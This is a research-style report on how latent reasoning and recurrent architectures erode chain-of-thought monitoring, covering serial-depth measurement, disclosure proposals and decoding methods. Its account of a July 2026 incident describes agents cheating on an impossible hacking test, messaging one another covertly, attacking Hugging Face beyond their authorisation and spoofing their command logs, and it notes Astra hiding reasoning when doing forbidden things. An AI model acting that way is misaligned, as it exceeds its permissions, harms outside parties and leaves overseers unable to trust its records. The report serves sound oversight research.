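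They then tested whether people could read the vectors. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, scores on mathematics, science and coding tests did not fall. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled words within ten places of the same position in the finished text. On Guan and colleagues' tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4.

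Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as deep. It considers work on reading internal states worthwhile, but doubts that this can fully replace reading a chain of thought and expects it to work less well as models grow. That expectation is a forecast, and the measurements are better evidence about DiffusionGemma itself than the rule is. Even so, the finished text is not a complete record of the model's computation. When asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for any final digit 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it.

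### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

The width is the length of the residual-stream vector, the context is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Nearly all of the depth comes from long sums. For example, suppose a model has 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. In each layer, three sums run over the width and take 12 steps each. Another runs over the inner part of the MLP, which is four times as wide, and takes 14. Comparing a query with a key takes 7 steps, combining information from the whole context takes 17, and smaller operations add 8. The total is 36 + 14 + 7 + 17 + 8 = 82 steps per layer, or 4,920 for one forward pass.

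| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 60 × 82 | 4,920 |
| Two full loops per token | 2 × 4,920 | 9,840 |
| 128 abstract tokens | 128 × 4,920 | 629,760 |
| 1,000 fed-back latent steps | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |
| Two loops with a shared cache, 1,000 tokens | about 1,000 × 4,920 | about 4.9 million |

The last row follows from a point Redwood Research added in November 2026, that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens if loops share a KV cache. With two loops per token, each token can add one more loop to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the model can be as deep as Coconut.

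These jumps are large by historical standards. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. It estimates that ordinary scaling doubles depth every three to four years, so adding a second loop increases depth by as much as several years of ordinary scaling would.

The absolute depth figures depend heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768, the approximation gives a depth of 1,976. Redwood Research's detailed count is 1,954, but DeepMind's is 4,490. Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one of its gates can replace several of DeepMind's. A figure is therefore useful only when compared with others from the same method. Redwood Research recommends that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

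Pachocki's statement has that form, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

### Why fixed filler adds no depth

Suppose a question is followed by some number of dots, chosen in advance. In a standard transformer, a layer's output at any position depends only on the layer below's outputs at that position and earlier ones. Each step along a path therefore moves up one layer, whether or not it also moves to a later position. In a 60-layer model, the path reaches the top after 60 steps, however many dots there are.

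From there, a result can return to the first layer only by affecting which token comes next. The next dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so no result can pass through it. The longest path therefore crosses 60 layers whether there are no dots, ten or 300.

Dots add positions, which lengthens the sum over the context, but doubling the text's length adds only one round per layer, or 60 steps on top of the 4,920.

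The argument fails for a looped model with a shared cache, where even identical dots would add serial depth. If a developer adopted that design, the reassuring results about filler tokens would no longer apply.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the same three questions. M marks answers based on a measurement, and I marks answers inferred from the design or from indirect results. Depth is given as a multiple of one pass through the model's layers, except for Astra. Nobody has measured depth directly in any of these cases.

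| Case | Does useful computation happen there? | Serial depth | Can anyone recover the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", tags and cues | Very little (I) | 1× (I) | Yes, the reasoning stays in the text (M) |
| Trained pause tokens and dots | Yes, on parallel tasks (M) | 1× (I) | Yes, in a small 3SUM model (M) |
| Filler in Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes (M) | 1× if it is a standard transformer (I) | Untested |
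| Dots in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 | Yes (M) | 1× (I) | 82% to 94% of intermediate values (M) |
| Abstract-CoT | Probably (I) | Up to 128× (I) | Untested |
| *Token Assorted* | Probably (I) | Up to 16× (I) | Unclear, since its decoder also sees the question (I) |
| Soft Thinking | Little beyond the top token (M) | 1×, or one pass per step if mixtures are opaque (I) | Mostly, from the top token (I) |
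| Coconut and CODI | Some on arithmetic, almost none in Coconut on logic puzzles (M) | About 7× with six vectors (I) | Full solutions for 65% to 93% of correct arithmetic answers (M) |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Some, with small gains (M) | One more pass per token (I) | Untested on ordinary text |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes, in case studies (M) | 1.1× or 28.6× (I) | Mostly (M) |
| Huginn and Ouro, separate caches | Yes, up to a point (M) | Rises with the number of loops (I) | Unclear, and dependent on the tool in Huginn (M) |
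| Looped models with a shared cache | Unknown for the added depth | Grows with every token (I) | Untested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, it does far more without written reasoning (M) | At most twice GPT-4's, by OpenAI's account | Outsiders cannot test it |

In these cases, more depth is not associated with more hidden computation. Some of the best evidence of hidden computation comes from filler dots in DeepSeek V3, which add no depth, while Coconut barely uses its extra depth on logic puzzles. Depth limits how many unwritten steps a model could chain together, but only experiments can show whether training teaches it to do so.

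The recovery figures also aren't comparable with each other. The pipeline for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 started from internal states without being given the answer, whereas the search of Coconut's and CODI's vectors looked for a known solution. Researchers have done the least decoding on designs whose depth grows with every token.

### Testing the measure

Redwood Research's rules depend on where a token's meaning came from, not on whether people can still read it. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into private shorthand, or if a developer trains a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass or to write less. Depth can therefore leave out large changes between models. Astra's depth is perhaps two or three times that of earlier OpenAI models, but AISI's estimate of the problems it can solve without writing rose 8.6-fold, and its control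 over its chain of thought also rose sharply.

Redwood Research says that the omission is deliberate, because nobody can know before training how garbled a chain of thought will become. It adds that if low depth required clean English, developers would have a reason to train the text to look clean whether or not it was honest. It also considered requiring that a model perform equally well when someone rewords its reasoning. That would expose many private codes, but developers can check it only after training. These are fair reasons for the omission when the measure is used to judge designs, but a low figure still gives no assurance about a finished model. Redwood Research presents depth as an addition to monitorability tests, not a substitute.

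The measure can also overstate a model's meaningful depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small sets of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, and each rescaling adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. These operations each take in only 16 numbers, use nothing the model has learned and could not carry out a plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw but argues that a company could justify leaving such steps out while disclosing very little about its design, and that the error is small compared with the thousandfold increase from feeding states back into the model.

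Its figures suggest that the rescaling is only part of the explanation. Removing the rescaling shortens the longest path by 25%, to at least 9,150 steps, or 150 per layer. The approximation gives fewer than 90 steps for a standard layer, even with a width of 8,192 and a context of a million tokens.

Kimi-K3 is harder to classify because some of its layers pass a running summary from each token to the next, which resembles unlimited recurrence but increases the model's depth only moderately. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, and a parallel calculation gives the same result with far fewer serial steps. Redwood Research considers the increase somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

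A third problem is that depth counts steps but doesn't measure how much information passes between them. In the worked example, 128 abstract tokens and 128 fed-back vectors both give a depth of 629,760, but each Abstract-CoT token carries at most six bits, far less than a vector can hold.

Redwood Research considered counting any output of a few bits as readable. Under that rule, Abstract-CoT would count as no deeper than ordinary written reasoning. Redwood kept the stricter rule because abstract tokens could be hard to monitor. It concedes, though, that Coconut-style vectors may start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller scale of training. A limit on bits would also need rules about caching, since one forward pass could store thousands of bits for later passes to use.

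The stricter rule makes sense for calculations whose running result is small, such as a long series of permutations. Six bits per step could carry that result without a monitor being able to read it. A detailed plan would be much harder to pass on at that rate, so developers could report the number of bits passed at each step alongside the depth.

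## What developers and overseers can do, and what it costs

Moving reasoning out of the text can save money. Kahn reports in Fortune that many businesses complain about the cost of the best models, and that recurrent depth can considerably reduce the computing power each prompt needs. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that one recent looped model gained about 30% in speed, and that its developers used the gain to make the model bigger.

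A developer gets that saving on every query. The value of readable reasoning is harder to plan for because it is very useful on a few queries but of little use on most. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how useful it can be.

### What the chains of thought added in July 2026

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string. Some of the vulnerabilities can't be exploited, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on the server that supplied their software packages. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

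METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the transcripts over six days at OpenAI.

The agents' 70,000 messages and files were readable too, so investigators could have reconstructed much of the attack without the chains of thought. The reasoning mainly added information about motives, and an agent could have several. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score them, 89 in finding solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents already had the correct string but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could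 not have improved their scores.

The reasoning also shows that the agents understood their permissions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

Written reasoning is especially useful when the record of actions is unreliable, because a monitor that sees only actions relies on that record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript recorded one command while another ran. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, although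 a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

Many of the transcripts behind this evidence ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Copies of Sol had also made up about 5% of the attackers. METR did not carefully check the counts of motives, and says it might not have noticed if Sol had misled it.

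Greenblatt said afterwards that the team had relied heavily on the chains of thought and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined its work. His view is credible because he took part in the analysis, but it is a judgement about a case that didn't happen. Rerunning the analysis on the same transcripts with the reasoning deleted would measure how much the chains of thought helped.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the stronger claim that monitoring could have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. The estimate also doesn't separate the contribution of monitoring the model's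 reasoning from that of monitoring its actions.

Since then, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Less than two weeks after OpenAI extended its monitoring in this way, its chief scientist wrote that the company could rely on the method less and less.

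### Clues or a complete record

Some people think written reasoning should never have been used to monitor models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways such reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then invent a justification. It may need the extra tokens for computation that the words don't reflect. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

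Weaknesses like these lead one commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* to call the technique too brittle for the field to coordinate around. Another suggests that readable reasoning gives people a false sense of understanding and that they might judge the risks more accurately without it. That commenter cites Anthropic's finding that Claude rationalised its actions in its chain of thought while hacking into outside services.

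Korbak and colleagues concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but argue that overseers need useful evidence. OpenAI has found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the same monitor. As an invented example, suppose that 1 agent in 100 is misbehaving, and that a monitor flags 60% of those agents and 1% of the others. If the monitor flags an agent, the chance that it is misbehaving rises from 1% to about 38%. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to about 0.4%. Overseers therefore have good reason to investigate flagged agents, but the lack of a flag is a fairly weak reason to trust an agent.

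The sceptics are right that clean reasoning should not be used as proof of good behaviour, and OpenAI has partly used it that way. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, objects that part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitoring reasoning that has become less informative. The 60% in the example could also be much lower in the cases that matter most, because Astra shortens its chain of thought disproportionately when it has information about a monitor and is doing something forbidden.

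The idea that people would be more careful without readable reasoning has less support. OpenAI reported that its monitoring of Astra had got worse, but still released the model. It did delay its largest training runs after the July incident, whose causes it could examine in detail.

### Limits on opaque designs

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the promise as welcome but vague, and says it needs a stated limit.

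OpenAI staff have asked for a commitment that covers other developers too. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading laboratory trains a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at frontier scale would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that laboratories should commit to preventing it. Korbak added that this day had not come, although OpenAI had reportedly just used recurrent depth in Astra. Any shared commitment would have to define which kinds of recurrence it rules out, and measures such as opaque serial depth are an attempt to do so.

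Developers could commit to restrictions on either a model's design or the finished model. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal from Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report externally verified serial depth and publish a policy on which architectures could harm monitorability. Shah and Dragan propose that developers show that any move away from written reasoning preserves monitorability, and suggest that regulation could protect transparent designs.

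A developer can apply a limit on architecture before paying for a training run, but such a limit would probably not have covered Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. A limit on measured monitorability would cover a decline from any cause, but it would take effect only once the model exists, when the developer loses most by holding it back.

Competition makes either kind of promise hard to keep. The developer of an opaque model gets the performance gain, while everyone loses evidence about what advanced models do. Davies and Bearman think that most leading developers value monitorability but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that their competitors will do the same. Even a false belief about a competitor could start a race. Within hours of the first report on Astra's architecture, Pachocki posted a clarification to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked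 off by confused reporting". It therefore matters that outsiders can verify whether developers are keeping their promises, as well as that developers make them.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks developers will also face pressure to keep models monitorable. The same leftover misalignment can do more damage in a more capable model, so he expects that responsible developers will soon be unable to proceed without good monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that careless developers could face this pressure too, because customers may refuse to use agents that nobody can check, but doubts that it will arrive in time. Customers may also put little pressure on a developer over harm to someone else. In the July incident, the agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

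Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory conditions for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. This would remove much of the competitive problem among the developers it covered. It would require measurements that outsiders can check.

### Publishing the indicators

In work published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to report regularly. They chose the five from 21 candidates, which they scored on criteria including how informative each was, how easily outsiders could verify it and how likely developers were to agree to it.

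| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for approved outsiders |
| Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the computation |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system |
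| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because each finds a different problem. They can plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can alter or remove steps and see whether the answer changes as it should. They can also paraphrase the reasoning. If accuracy drops even though the meaning appears unchanged, the model's answers depended on something in the exact wording that a reader would miss.

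Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. All three reported uplift in full and the other four indicators only in part. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their own ratings support a weaker conclusion, since no developer has yet reported those four in full.

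The published results are also hard to compare because there is no standard test. OpenAI found that Astra had far more control over its chain of thought than its predecessors. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1 with the best-performing prompt. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length. These results hint that a more capable model need not gain this kind of control, and that Astra's increase might be avoidable. They would be good evidence for this if they came from the same test.

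Davies and Bearman regret the lack of standard methods, but deliberately don't prescribe any. They want developers to be free to adopt better tests, and worry that a fixed test would be easier to game. These concerns are reasonable, but without common tests, outsiders can't make comparisons like the one above. A better compromise would be for developers to report a small common set of tests alongside their own.

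Access is the most valuable indicator, but it also carries the most risk for developers. Competitors could use raw chains of thought to train their own models, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic has warned that sharing architectural details carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. METR had this kind of access for its investigation, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. METR also could not run the main model involved.

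In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says that measuring monitorability and using the results in training and deployment decisions has no significant downsides. Publishing the results is not enough by itself. OpenAI still released Astra despite heavy criticism of its report on the model, and Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not preserve monitorability.

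### Reading internal states instead

A developer that wants a more opaque design can try to show that people can still read its internal states, as Engels and colleagues did in June 2026 for DiffusionGemma. The blended vectors that the model passes from one revision of its draft to the next made this difficult.

Each blend contains every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability. Suppose at one position "Paris" has 60%, "Lyon" has 30%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 10%. A reader would see Paris and Lyon, but the model could be using the pattern in that last 10% to pass on other information.

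Engels and colleagues removed the pattern by giving all the unlikely tokens the same score and leaving the likely ones unchanged. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens hurt the model's performance no more than the 3% cut-off did. These flattened blends differ from the ones used in training, so the test should, if anything, be too strict. The 3% cut-off is easier to interpret, because late in the process one token often has nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary.

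This suggests that a developer could leave the restriction on in normal use, with no measured loss of performance. Overseers would then know that each vector carried only a few candidate words. They would also have much more to read, because a block of 256 tokens usually goes through 12 to 16 revisions. Following one block would mean reading about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, plus the alternatives at each position.

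Readable drafts also don't show how one draft led to the next. Any position can change in response to any other, including later ones, so the model can work out the end of a passage before the beginning. Engels and colleagues call this a problem of algorithmic transparency and have so far studied it only through case studies. They also warn that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the vectors towards the embeddings of ordinary words, whereas Coconut's does not. Even in a design like DiffusionGemma's, extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes could make the vectors harder to read.

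Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, are meant for states that no single word can describe. They describe a state in English, then rebuild the state from that description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information. But the missing information might be what an overseer needed, and wording that helps a model rebuild the state may not mean the same thing to a person.

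Commenters on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* expect autoencoders that describe a model's internal state to work on looped models too. They note that the method needs two models fine-tuned from the one under study, so a developer would probably have to train a new pair for each system. One commenter expects the descriptions to be substantially less useful than a chain of thought, because the model doesn't use them in its computation. If a model writes "561" and squares it in the next step, an error in the written number makes the result wrong. If an autoencoder describes the same state as "560", the model still continues correctly, so nothing reveals the mistake.

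Another commenter decoded Ouro's output after each loop and found that more than 95% of tokens never changed. An overseer could focus on the tokens that did change, but many of those changes affected only the phrasing, and the decoded output didn't show why any of them occurred.

Reading internal states would be difficult at the scale of the July incident. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 7,000 numbers produces 420 billion numbers over a million-token transcript, or about 840 gigabytes at two bytes each. The text takes up a few megabytes. Overseers could avoid storing the numbers by running the transcript through the model again. This requires access to the model, and OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from using the main model behind the attack, though METR could still read the chains of thought.

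Tools of this kind can already supplement written reasoning, as the decoded dots in DeepSeek V3 show for clean numerical steps. Pachocki hopes to combine the two by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. But Redwood Research doubts that such tools can fully replace a chain of thought, and Korbak wrote in September that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

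### Training models to be easier to monitor

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's rule is to reward the result of a model's reasoning and not supervise the reasoning itself. This has been the company's main way of trying to keep chains of thought informative. Punishing a model for incriminating thoughts can teach it to stop writing them down while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI also hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, largely to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

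Avoiding training on chains of thought may help keep agents from disguising their thoughts. The July agents put great effort into faking their recorded actions but none into disguising their thoughts. METR suggests this could be because OpenAI avoids such training, though the agents might also have picked up the idea that they didn't need to disguise their thoughts from reading about how such scorers work.

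Restraint did not stop the decline in Astra's monitorability, and asking the model to be more open doesn't seem to help. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that, on tests of cheating, prompts could make the model less monitorable but not more. The remaining option is training. Behavior Cue Reasoning is a modest example, in which small models learned to state their current best answer as they worked.

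Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, with a training objective based on mutual information. For a prompt X, a chain of thought C and an output Y, the relevant quantity is:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The formula measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

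Suppose a model cheats on a coding task half the time. Before reading its reasoning, an overseer has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat this time. Reasoning that always shows whether the model will cheat removes that whole bit. If the model writes "Weasel" every time, the uncertainty stays the same, and no monitor could do better than guess from that text. Rewarding the model for how much its reasoning reduces this uncertainty pushes it away from empty reasoning, and nobody has to label thoughts as good or bad.

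A high value doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use the text. The model could write "Weasel" whenever it cheats and "Otter" whenever it doesn't. The text would then carry the full bit of information about cheating, but only a reader who knew the code could use it. The model could also copy its finished program into the chain of thought. This would remove nearly all uncertainty about the output, but a monitor would learn nothing that it couldn't learn by waiting for the program. A developer could detect this copying by measuring uplift over monitors that see only actions.

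To rule out a private code, a developer could reward the model when an actual monitor correctly predicts its behaviour from the text. But the model would then learn to satisfy that particular monitor, and its reasoning might become less useful to others. This reward would also conflict with the task reward whenever cheating scores highly and admitting to it risks losing that score. The reward for monitorability would have to outweigh the gain from concealment, and a developer can't easily predict how large that gain will be.

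Training for monitorability calls for caution because it could have side effects, such as giving models more control over their reasoning. Anthropic accidentally trained some Claude models on their chains of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did, though the link is unproven. Developers who train for monitorability will need tests in which they know what influenced the model without having to read its reasoning, such as comparing its answers with and without a planted hint. They will also have to keep those tests out of training.
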